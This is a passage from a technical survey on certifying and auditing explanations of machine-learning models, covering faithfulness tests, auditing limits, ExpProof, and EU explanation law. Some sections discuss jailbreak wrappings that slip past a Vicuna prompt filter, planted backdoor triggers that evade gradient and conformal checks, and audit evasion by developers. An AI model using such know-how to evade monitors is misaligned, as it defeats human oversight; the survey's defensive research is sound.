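The last set of tests uses a filter for prompts to Vicuna-7B, a chat model with seven billion weights. The filter makes 500 copies of a prompt, deletes a random 40 per cent of the words from each, and checks the model's responses for keywords that mark the request as harmful. It blocks the prompt if more than a tenth of the copies are marked harmful. Wang and Jia tested it on harmful requests combined with three published kinds of text designed to get past a model's refusals. For the prompts it blocked, they checked whether the explanation pointed to the request or to the added text.

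With 20 words listed, EnsembleSHAP found 88 per cent of the request's words when the wrapping was a string of machine-generated characters, compared with 89 per cent for LIME and 87 per cent for Shapley values. For the two wrappings in fluent prose, EnsembleSHAP found 53 and 52 per cent, LIME 45 and 49 per cent, and Shapley values 50 and 26 per cent. Two newer kinds of attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo produced much longer prompts, so Wang and Jia scored ten-word segments. Deleting the highest-scoring fifth of the segments reversed the filter's verdict in 88 per cent of cases for one kind of attack and 94 per cent for the other.

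None of these results is certified, because the theorem assumes a majority vote and this filter blocks a prompt on a tenth of the votes. The recall figures also leave out the prompts the filter let through, which matter most to an overseer. The filter let through 1 per cent of the prompts with machine-generated characters, but 10 and 32 per cent of those with prose wrappings.

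## Certified methods and heuristic saliency on tests of faithfulness

A certified explanation can still score badly on the usual tests of faithfulness, because they measure properties other than the one the certificate proves. Few experiments, apart from the comparison that favours EnsembleSHAP, compare certified explanations directly with heuristic ones. Some of the apparent advantages in those experiments follow from the definitions and would appear with any data.

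### What a proof of sufficiency implies

A verified sufficient explanation is guaranteed to pass every sufficiency test whose replacement values lie inside the region of the proof. But the usual sufficiency score is computed with all the other features removed at once, and a proof over a small box around an image doesn't cover a blank background. Even a proof that does would guarantee only the predicted class, not its probability. If a two-class model's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51 when only the named features remain, the prediction is unchanged, but the drop of 0.48 is a poor sufficiency score.

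A proof of sufficiency implies nothing about comprehensiveness, which measures how far the output falls when the named features are removed. On the toy filter's input P = (1, 1, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient explanations are {t} and {a, b}. Both have a comprehensiveness of 0, because the filter still approves when either set is removed and the other remains. SHAP ranks t first, with a and b tied for second, so its top two features are t and either a or b. Removing that pair makes the filter reject, which gives the maximum comprehensiveness of 1. The pair is also sufficient, so the heuristic scores higher than the proved explanations on comprehensiveness and the same on sufficiency. The proved explanations score lower because a minimal explanation gives one reason for the output and leaves out any backup.

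### Verified sets against Anchors and LIME

Bassan and colleagues made the fairest measurement, finding that at most a quarter of the explanations from Anchors and SIS were sufficient even within a tiny box. In the other test, Wu and colleagues pasted Anchors explanations onto other images, and the results depended heavily on how many images they used. Anchors looked fairly reliable with 10 backgrounds, when 85 per cent of the digit explanations and 72 per cent of the sign explanations preserved the prediction every time. With 100 backgrounds the figures fell to 52 and 23 per cent, and with 1,000 most explanations failed. In one case, a new background changed the prediction for a "keep right" sign to "yield" with 99.92 per cent confidence.

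They did not put LIME through this test, because robustness is not one of its main goals, but they did compare sizes:

| Method | Digits: pixels / seconds | Traffic signs: pixels / seconds |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 181 / 175 | 357 / 854 |
| LIME | 433 / 9 | 453 / 8 |
| Anchors | 495 / 13 | 558 / 26 |

The smaller size of the VeriX explanations is weak evidence of quality, because their size depends on how large a change they have to withstand, and the size of LIME's explanations depends on how many patches the user asks for. The comparison covers only size, time and robustness, so it doesn't show how VeriX would do on a deletion test.

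### Deletion tests of certified maps

Anani and colleagues ran a deletion test on their pixel-level certified maps, using the ResNet-18 classifier. They set the pixels certified as important to zero, starting with those certified at the strictest cutoff, and recorded the model's confidence in the correct class after each step. For maps computed at the input, confidence dropped most steeply after the first step with LRP and RISE, and least with Grad-CAM. For maps from the last layer, the first step changed the prediction with most methods.

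All the maps in this test were certified, so the test ranks attribution methods but doesn't show whether certification made any of them more faithful. The test also deleted different numbers of pixels for different methods. At the input, most gradient-based and activation-based maps had hardly any pixels certified as important, so Grad-CAM's small drop may only mean that there was little to delete.

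The last-layer results expose a flaw in the deletion test. At that layer, plain gradients and guided backpropagation caused steep drops, although their certified maps were an almost constant grid that located objects no better than chance. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting pixels in a grid disrupts the classifier wherever the object is. If so, these methods score well on the test because they damage the image.

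They compare certified with uncertified maps on their localisation test, which uses grids of four pictures. Certification raised the score for gradient-based and activation-based maps at the input. At the last layer, it raised the score only for RISE. The improvement may come from discarding misplaced pixels, as they suggest, but the two scores are also calculated differently. The uncertified score adds up attribution values, while the certified one counts pixels above a cutoff.

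### Sanity checks and retraining

A test can avoid damaged inputs by changing the model instead. Yeh and colleagues did this by giving a classifier's final layer random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) had introduced such checks, which randomise either the model or its training data. Guided backpropagation shows why they are useful. In Anani and colleagues' picture grids, it mainly highlighted edges, whichever picture they asked about. But sanity checks can only rule methods out, because a map may change with the model and still mark the wrong features.

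Researchers then came to doubt the tests as well. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) recounts that Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability checks from psychometrics in 2020 and found that saliency metrics don't all measure the same thing. Hooker and colleagues had meanwhile proposed ROAR, which replaces the highest-ranked features with uninformative values, trains a new model on the altered data and measures the loss of accuracy. Retraining makes the replacement values familiar to the model, but the result applies to the retrained models, whereas an overseer usually has to assess the deployed one.

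*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared ROAR with a test with known answers. Katakam generated three datasets from formulas that use only five or six of 20 features, trained a network on each, and measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the scores implied by the formula. The ROAR columns show the area under the accuracy curve on two real datasets; a lower area is better.

| Method | Linear formula | Nonlinear formula | Formula with interactions | ROAR, income data | ROAR, credit data |
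|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.397 | 0.376 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.394 | 0.381 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.395 | 0.374 |

LIME did worst by far on the formula with interactions but had the best ROAR score on the credit data, where all the methods scored about the same. This is partly because ROAR tests a ranking averaged over the whole dataset, while the formulas test individual explanations.

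The known answers also have a weakness, because they come from the formula and not from the network. The networks fitted their noisy training labels perfectly but were right on only 84 to 92 per cent of new examples, so they may well have used irrelevant features. A faithful explanation would then include those features and score lower for it. Katakam's own method had the highest rank correlation on all three formulas. It filters out directions in which the network's gradients are weak across the training data, so it could also remove a rare trigger.

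### Criteria that reverse a ranking

Even on a model whose behaviour is fully known, the standard criteria can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues write each criterion as

faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω)], with comparisons ω drawn from a distribution ν

Here ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, ℓ grades the model's response to each, and A combines the grades, usually by averaging. Eight published criteria can be written in this form. Some reward scores that predict changes in the output, some reward marking features that change the output when disturbed, and the rest check whether keeping the marked features in place preserves the output.

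Their worked example has four features, all present, and a model score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Features 1 and 2 alone give a score of 1, and features 3 and 4 alone give 6. Map M assigns the features 12, 3, 2 and 1, while map N assigns them 2, 1, 4 and 3. For infidelity, the alterations are the four single removals, so M has no error and N has

¼ · [(2 − 12)² + (1 − 3)² + (4 − 2)² + (3 − 1)²] = 28

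The other two criteria use each map's top two features:

| Criterion | Map M, top two {1, 2} | Map N, top two {3, 4} | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0 | 28 | M |
| Sufficiency score (lower is better) | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 | N |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 1 = 19 | N |

Map M exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but it loses on both of the other criteria. Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone lowers the model's score only a little, but removing both lowers it by 19. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the reversal doesn't depend on features that work against each other.

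An invented example proves that reversals can happen, but not that they are common. Katakam's measurements do include a mild reversal on the linear formula, where LIME was best at picking out the top features and Katakam's method was best at ranking all of them.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A faithful explanation must be accurate, but a set of highlighted words has no definite meaning. It could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that they are enough to support it. A proof of sufficiency removes this ambiguity because the theorem states the claim, but someone still has to decide whether that is the claim they need.

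Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, listing the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. When either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting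 only one changes nothing, so both would score zero.

### Agreement and validity

A more demanding definition comes from Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. Agreement means that the scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, for example by removing a word. If Δ is the observed change in the output and Δ̂ the change that the scores imply, then

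|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for every intervention in a stated family, where ξ is the tolerance. Validity means that training prepared the model for those interventions. If the model has never met a blanked-out word, its response to one is a guess and not evidence about the word's role.

By this standard, Madsen and colleagues find that no common method applied after training comes with a guarantee, though they accept that each can succeed in a given case. Gradients fail on agreement because they measure the effect of a tiny change, when people usually want to know the effect of removing something. SHAP and occlusion fail on validity because zeros and random words are unfamiliar to most models. These verdicts rest on earlier literature, not new measurements, and Guide Labs, the company behind the paper, built the alternative the paper proposes.

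Their alternative is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights that was trained to fill in masked words. Its training inputs included masks, so they use a mask as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. They describe the whole path from mask to word as states the model was trained on. However, the points in between are blends of a mask and a word, which masking whole words never produces, so only the two ends of the path are clearly valid.

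Certified methods meet one of the two conditions more reliably than the other. A verified sufficient explanation predicts that the output won't change anywhere in the region, and the proof guarantees agreement with that prediction. Validity is doubtful if free pixels can take any value, since most of the resulting images are unlike anything in the training data. Multiplicative Smoothing does better on validity because Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on masked inputs. But an overseer shouldn't always require validity, because attackers can use inputs the model wasn't trained to handle, and a proof about its behaviour on those inputs is still useful.

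### SHAP scores against measured effects

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attribution scores with the effects of changing features inside GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal activations as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. They then trained two small classifiers, called probes, to judge from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive. SHAP and other methods scored the features by their effect on a probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed then raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how far this moved the model from "awful" towards "wonderful" as the next word.

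| Probe | Scores | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

Only the correlations of 0.26 and above remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On the neural probe, SHAP and the two gradient-based methods agreed much more closely, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly warn that agreement between methods is not evidence that any of them is faithful.

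The experiment is weaker evidence against SHAP than the table suggests. SHAP values are exact for a linear probe, so the weak correlations can't come from a faulty description of the probe. The probe and GPT-2 are different models, and they may use the features differently. The correlation with signed effects is near zero partly because the table uses SHAP values averaged over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in those sentences and in the 100 background sentences. Both groups are random samples from one dataset, so the sign of that difference is largely chance.

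Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem, but they also correlated only weakly with the effect. Among features active in the sentence, SHAP scores for the linear probe had a correlation of 0.20 with the size of the effect and 0.14 with its signed value.

A further test used pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. When the edit added a clause expressing sentiment, a feature that had changed outranked one that hadn't about 79 per cent of the time. When the edit deleted the only sentiment word, this fell to 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Yet GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of those pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so none of them stands out. All these results come from one layer of a small, old model on one task.

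### Certifying the score itself

If no attribution method is reliably faithful, one could at least try to certify how faithful its explanations are on a given kind of input. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, propose doing this with conformal prediction. The method takes a score, such as infidelity, on n calibration inputs and sorts the results. If a new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any rank. It therefore exceeds the k-th smallest calibration score with probability at most α if

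k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 calibration inputs and α = 0.1, the bound is the 90th smallest score. It requires no assumptions about the model's inner workings. Shakhovska and colleagues would issue a certificate when a lower bound on faithfulness is high enough and an upper bound on the explanation's instability is low enough. Reweighting the calibration scores extends the guarantee to inputs that differ from the calibration data by a bounded amount. If inputs differ by more than that, the system should abstain.

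A test of the framework used 30,066 Telegram messages and a linear model that predicts which messages people will forward widely. When trained on 300 messages, the model met its target for reliable predictions, but its average attributions had moved too far from a reference profile, so the explanation failed certification. When trained on 2,400 messages, the model missed the prediction target as the news changed between January and May, while its attributions hardly moved.

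These experiments measure stability, not faithfulness. Shakhovska and colleagues count faithfulness as exact for the linear model because the scores add up to the change in output. This property, the completeness axiom, is enough to establish faithfulness for a linear model but, by Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, not for a complex one. The failure with 300 messages isn't a failure of faithfulness either, because a model trained on less data learns different weights, and an accurate explanation has to reflect them. A conformal bound on infidelity would address faithfulness more directly, but it would depend on the chosen alterations, as infidelity itself does.

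They justify certifying explanations with a theorem about hidden features. Two models can have identical prediction statistics on clean data even if one of them also responds to a feature that is always zero there. The toy filter and a copy without the trigger are an example, since they agree on all eight inputs with t = 0. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-weight language model, a planted phrase eventually worked 99 per cent of the time, while the certificate for predictions on clean data barely changed.

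In the theorem's construction, the hidden feature has a fixed weight, so the model's gradient reveals it even on clean inputs. A trigger that needs two features at once can have a gradient of zero on inputs that contain neither. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover such a trigger either, because an input that contains it is not exchangeable with clean calibration data. The system is supposed to abstain on unfamiliar inputs, but a monitor that checks for drift in the data as a whole may not flag a single request containing a code phrase.

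## Checking explanations supplied by a developer the overseer does not trust

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the assessment worked, the credit agency sent her information indicating that her credit standing was very good. The EU's Court of Justice decided the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). She could see that something was wrong because the explanation contradicted the decision, but a false explanation can also be consistent with the decision.

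The guarantees described so far assume that whoever computes the explanation is honest and has access to the model. Often a company gives the overseer only predictions and explanations, not the model. The company may have computed the explanations from a different model or chosen settings that produce favorable ones. Developers can also build models that make improper decisions but produce explanations that look acceptable.

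### Comparing explanations with other decisions

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how well an auditor can check explanations by pooling many decisions and their explanations. They treat the explanation of a decision on x as a claim that the model f behaves like a simple rule g within a region R of inputs around x. For Anchors on tabular data, R is a box with a range for each feature, and g gives the same answer everywhere in it. For gradient methods and LIME, R is roughly a ball around x and g is a linear rule. SHAP doesn't fit the framework, because its scores don't belong to any particular region.

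The auditor receives n inputs drawn at random from the data, with the prediction and explanation for each, and nothing else. In hiring, these could be the decisions and explanations that n applicants received. To check one applicant's explanation, the auditor looks for other applicants in its region and counts how often g gets their decisions wrong:

local loss at x = P(g(z) ≠ f(z) | z lies in R)

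The auditor then chooses a threshold γ and estimates the explainability loss, which is the share of inputs whose local loss is at least γ. An estimate counts as accurate if it is within ε₂ of the true share, with some leeway for inputs whose local loss is within a factor of 1 ± ε₁ of γ.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that passing this audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient. For instance, if the trigger t is rare, the toy filter's developer can explain the rejection of Q = (1, 0, 1, 0) with the rule "the filter rejects every request with b = 0" and pass at any reasonable γ. A region that contains only x has a local loss of zero, but it gives the overseer no information beyond the prediction.

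### How the number of decisions grows

How much data the auditor needs depends mainly on the locality λ, the smallest probability, over all explanations, that a random input falls in the explanation's region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an auditor who splits the data in two and tests the explanations from one part on the decisions in the other. Up to constants and logarithms, this takes at most

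n = 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

The second term arises because measuring a loss near γ to within γε₁ takes up to about 1/(γ²ε₁²) inputs from the region, and only a share λ of the data falls there.

No auditor can do much better in general. For every auditor there is a classifier and a set of explanations on which the estimate is wrong with probability at least ⅓ whenever

n ≤ 1/(2592 · λ^(1 − 8ε))

where ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂ and must be below 1/48. The theorem needs only mild conditions on the data, mainly that some feature varies continuously. It describes a worst case, which is a sensible case to plan for when the developer chooses both the model and the explanations.

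The proof uses a family of classifiers for which fewer than m inputs in a region reveal nothing about which classifier is in use, where m is roughly 1/ε. So an auditor cannot combine weak evidence from many regions that each contain few inputs. The exponent is slightly below 1 because, by chance, a few regions collect m inputs while most are still empty.

Explanations of complex models tend to cover only tiny regions. In an example by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the classifier assigns one class to the middle sphere and another to the inner and outer spheres. A large ball around a point on the outer sphere contains so much of the curved middle sphere that no linear rule fits. In this example, any explanation that uses a ball and a linear rule either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the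 data.

Substituting λ = 3^(1−d) and ε = 0.01 into the lower bound shows how fast it can grow. This is only an illustration, because the bound applies to boxes with a constant rule, not balls with a linear one.

| Features d | Share of the data in the region | Decisions that are still too few |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 84,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 69 trillion | 2.1 billion |

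For a digit image of 784 pixels, the number in the last column would have 341 digits. Tabular data with few columns is more favourable, because Anchors tries to make its boxes cover as much of the data as possible, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider such explanations auditable. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) studies a related learning problem and supports their negative result for explanations with small regions.

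Much of the difficulty arises because the auditor cannot choose the inputs. An auditor who can generate realistic inputs inside one region and query the model on them needs 738 queries to measure that region's local loss to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the number of features. But a developer who recognises the audit may answer those queries differently from ordinary ones. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) addresses this by having the provider commit to a database in advance. The auditor then queries the database privately, so the provider doesn't learn which entries the auditor wants.

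Heuristic checks need less data but give no guarantees. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) test whether an explanation's top-ranked features are enough to predict the model's output from its outputs on similar inputs. They report that the check detected falsified explanations of discriminatory models in every test. The check could still accept the wrong feature if two are correlated. For example, if c always equals t in the data, c predicts the toy filter's decisions as well as t does.

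### Honest explanations that reveal little

The overseer may learn little about the model even from a correctly computed explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start with all the models that could have produced a given prediction and keep those that would also have produced the explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels. A gradient at one point fails this test if the model can be any differentiable function, because it barely constrains the function's values elsewhere. SHAP and Anchors fail it for decision trees of unlimited depth.

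These explanations become informative if the developer also attests that the model is simple, for instance that a tree is shallow or, for gradients, that the model's slopes and curvature are limited. They also become informative if the developer attests that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. A certificate that the unsmoothed gradient is stable would therefore be useful in a way its critics might overlook, provided that the overseer can check it.

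The definition is demanding. It was useful to learn from LIME that a newsgroup classifier relied on words from message headers, whether or not this reduced the complexity of the remaining set of possible classifiers. An overseer with a specific suspicion needs evidence about that suspicion, which can be much easier to get than an explanation that meets the definition.

### When explanations save queries

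In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked out how much explanations help an auditor test the suspicion that a model is sensitive to a particular feature. A model is sensitive to gender, for example, if it gives different predictions for some pair of inputs that differ only in gender. The auditor knows the type of model and chooses the inputs, and the developer answers each query with a truthful prediction and explanation. If more than a share ε of all such pairs get different predictions, the auditor must detect this with probability at least 1 − δ. If no pair does, the auditor must never report that the model is sensitive.

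Without explanations, an auditor who already suspects a particular feature can test it on random pairs. About 3,000 pairs are enough for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. On the toy filter, changing t changes the decision in six of the eight possible pairs, so three random pairs reveal the dependence on t with 98 per cent probability.

| Explanation | Model | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None, random pairs | Any | about (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) pairs |
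| Counterfactual | Linear classifier | 1 |
| Anchor | Linear classifier | proportional to d · log(1/ε), as without explanations |
| Decision path | Decision tree | up to the number of nodes |

A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input with a different prediction. For a linear model, the shortest path across the decision boundary is parallel to the weight vector. If the weights are 2, 0 and 1, the counterfactual changes the first feature twice as much as the third and leaves the second unchanged. The auditor can therefore learn which features the model uses from a single query.

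An anchor can be true but still useless to an overseer. A linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin gives the same prediction at every point on the ray from the origin through x, so an anchor that contains only points on this ray gives the overseer no information beyond the prediction. More typical anchors helped in Yadav and colleagues' experiments. On census income data, they cut the number of queries needed to learn the model's weights by more than half.

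With decision trees, the developer returns the path the input took through the tree. If the suspected feature isn't on the path, the auditor changes a value on the path to reach another branch. On average, this took far fewer queries than the worst case allows. Auditing a credit-default tree with 1,030 nodes took 54 queries, compared with 905 for random testing, and auditing a census tree with 188 nodes took 11, compared with 248. But the method treats any feature on a path as sensitive, which can cause a false alarm when both branches of a split lead to the same predictions.

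For other model types, Yadav and colleagues propose tracking every model that fits the answers so far, choosing the query that eliminates the most of them, and stopping when the remaining models agree on the property. This works in theory for any finite class of models, but the list for a neural network would be far too long to maintain.

All these savings depend on the developer's honesty. If the developer answers every query with a model other than the one being audited, the auditor can't detect it. If the predictions are genuine but the explanations may be false, the auditor can test the explanations, but this can take more queries than they save. Checking an anchor's stated precision to within 1 percentage point takes about 18,000 queries at 95 per cent confidence, whereas 300 random pairs are enough to detect a sensitivity that affects 1 per cent of pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore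 advise auditors who expect lies not to use anchors. Counterfactuals are also hard to check, because this requires showing that no closer input gets a different prediction.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue more generally that explanation methods applied after training can't certify that a model reasons fairly, because fairness depends on causal relations that observational data don't determine. This calls for caution about indirect discrimination, for instance through income. An auditor with honest query access can still test whether the model responds to gender itself by changing only that feature.

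### Proving that the developer ran LIME correctly

Cryptography can rule out some of the lies. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, combine two standard tools. A commitment is a short string computed from the model's weights. It doesn't reveal the weights, but the developer can't later substitute different ones. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer convince a customer that a calculation on secret data is correct without revealing the data. The protocol works as follows:

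1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and commits to a secret random number. The architecture of the model is public.
2. The customer sends an input and another random number.
3. The two numbers together determine the altered copies of the input that LIME uses, so neither side can pick convenient ones.
4. The developer returns the prediction, the explanation and a proof that the copies, the model's outputs on them and the fitted linear model are all correct.
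5. The customer checks the proof against the commitment.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so ExpProof checks the linear fit without repeating the optimisation inside the proof. The developer supplies a linear model and a lower bound on the error that any linear model could achieve. If the supplied model's error is close to that bound, no other linear model could do much better.

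Yadav and colleagues tested several versions of LIME with 300 altered copies per input. Producing a proof for a neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes, checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was at most 13 kilobytes long. They also built BorderLIME, which first searches for a nearby point where the prediction changes and explains the model there. With the same sampling method for both, the costs were:

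| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Checking the proof | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The models were very small. The neural networks had two layers of 16 neurons, the random forests had five or six trees, and the data were tabular, with 14 to 23 features. The networks also lost about 1 per cent of accuracy because the cryptographic software required rounded weights. A proof for a larger model would have to cover 300 runs of that model, so a proof for a language model would take far more computation.

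A valid proof shows that the developer used the committed model for both the prediction and the explanation and followed the agreed algorithm, but not that LIME is faithful to the model. In the version of the toy filter whose features count as present above 0.5, if LIME changes each feature of Q by at most 0.2, the filter rejects all 300 copies. The explanation then contains no evidence about b or t, but the proof is still valid. BorderLIME would search further away and might reach the point where b or t starts to count, depending on the directions it tried.

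ExpProof also can't rule out that someone trained the model to have innocent-looking explanations. Yadav and colleagues note that ruling this out would require a further proof about how the developer trained the model.

The same cryptography could in principle support stronger claims. Zero-knowledge proofs exist for any statement with a certificate that a computer can check efficiently. If a verifier produces a short enough proof that the named features are sufficient, the developer could show a customer that such a proof exists for the committed model. The customer would then have a guarantee about how the model behaves, not only that LIME was run correctly.

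Statistical claims may take less computation to support. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes protocols in which the model's owner runs the many evaluations behind a claim about average behaviour and the auditor checks far fewer. An explanation's local loss is such an average if the test inputs come from the region the explanation covers.

### Confidentiality and direct access

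An auditor with the weights avoids all of these problems with queries, and can recompute the explanations, choose the settings and, for a small enough model, run a verifier. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a third party with more access is the only option for complex models with many features.

Developers have serious reasons to resist these checks. A model can be valuable intellectual property, and even answering an audit's queries reveals part of it. For a linear model, the counterfactual that settles the audit in one query also reveals all the weights up to scale. For a decision tree, each decision path reveals part of the tree. The records needed to check a model may also contain other people's personal data. But secrecy makes it easier to swap models unnoticed, and a bank that discriminates has an interest in hiding the evidence from its customers.

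*XAudit* suggests that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the auditor's queries. Combining such access with a commitment would make the check stronger. The auditor could inspect the weights once and confirm that they match the published commitment, and customers could later verify that their decisions come from the model the auditor examined. ExpProof alone needs no trusted party, but it doesn't assure customers that anyone has examined the model.

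### What the law requires

EU data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice held that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand them. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

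The Austrian court had also asked whether the customer must be able to verify the explanation. Its expert had proposed giving her the formula, her values and a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after. Such a list would have allowed an audit much like the one Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse. The Court of Justice didn't generally require this kind of verification. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a general rule exempting trade secrets from disclosure.

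The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for decisions made with certain high-risk systems. Under *Article 86*, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The duty falls on the deployer, such as a bank, which may have bought the system and have no access to its weights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

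According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify these systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the same date for the postponed requirements on those systems. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

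Neither Article 86 nor the judgment requires a provable property, such as sufficiency or stability, or a proof that the company computed the explanation correctly. The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be true, but authorities and courts have to find out whether it is. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for guidelines that make explanations detailed enough for people to recognise violations and file complaints, but it doesn't ask for proofs either.

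Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current explanation methods could satisfy Article 86 without additional information about the model. Their theorem doesn't settle that legal question, because a rejected applicant may still learn which entry to dispute from a counterfactual that is uninformative about a complex model as a whole. The Court of Justice had in mind this use of explanations to dispute a decision.

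## Do attributions help auditors find hidden behaviour?

An auditor looking for hidden behaviour doesn't know in advance which decisions to examine, unlike someone disputing a credit decision. To test whether explanations help, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and measure whether people or AI agents can find it. None of the attributions in these experiments came with a certificate.

### Hospital tags and false alarms

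Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on irrelevant cues. In a set of hand X-rays sorted by age group, they added a hospital's tag to the training images of children who had not reached puberty. Their other cues were a stripe pattern and a blurred background, and they also used knee X-rays and dog photographs. To check whether a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as defective if more than 85 per cent of its predictions switched to the class associated with the cue, and as clean if fewer than 10 per cent switched for every cue.

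They compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. On tagged hand X-rays, they compared the defective models' heatmaps with an ideal one that marks only the tag. The similarity was about 0.65 for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and 0.81 for guided backpropagation. Someone who already suspects the tag can therefore usually confirm this by looking at heatmaps of tagged images. None of the methods was reliable for the blurred background.

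The maps also raised false alarms. A conspicuous tag tends to stand out in a heatmap whether or not the model uses it. Clean models ignore the tag, but their maps still had a similarity to the ideal map for a defective model of 0.46 to 0.61 on the same X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on tagged dog photographs.

An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may have only untagged images. On untagged hand X-rays, the maps from the defective and clean models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. The figures only weakly support this, since a similarity of 0.35 means the maps look quite different. But two clean models trained separately would probably also have different maps, and an auditor normally has only one model to look at.

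Their user study is better evidence. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned only some participants about possible irrelevant cues. The median rating of the defective model was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among people who also saw SmoothGrad maps, with or without the warning. The maps made people more doubtful, but only lowered the median to the middle of the scale. The median fell to 2 only among people who had the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on concepts the user specifies.

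### A reply: information that people can't see

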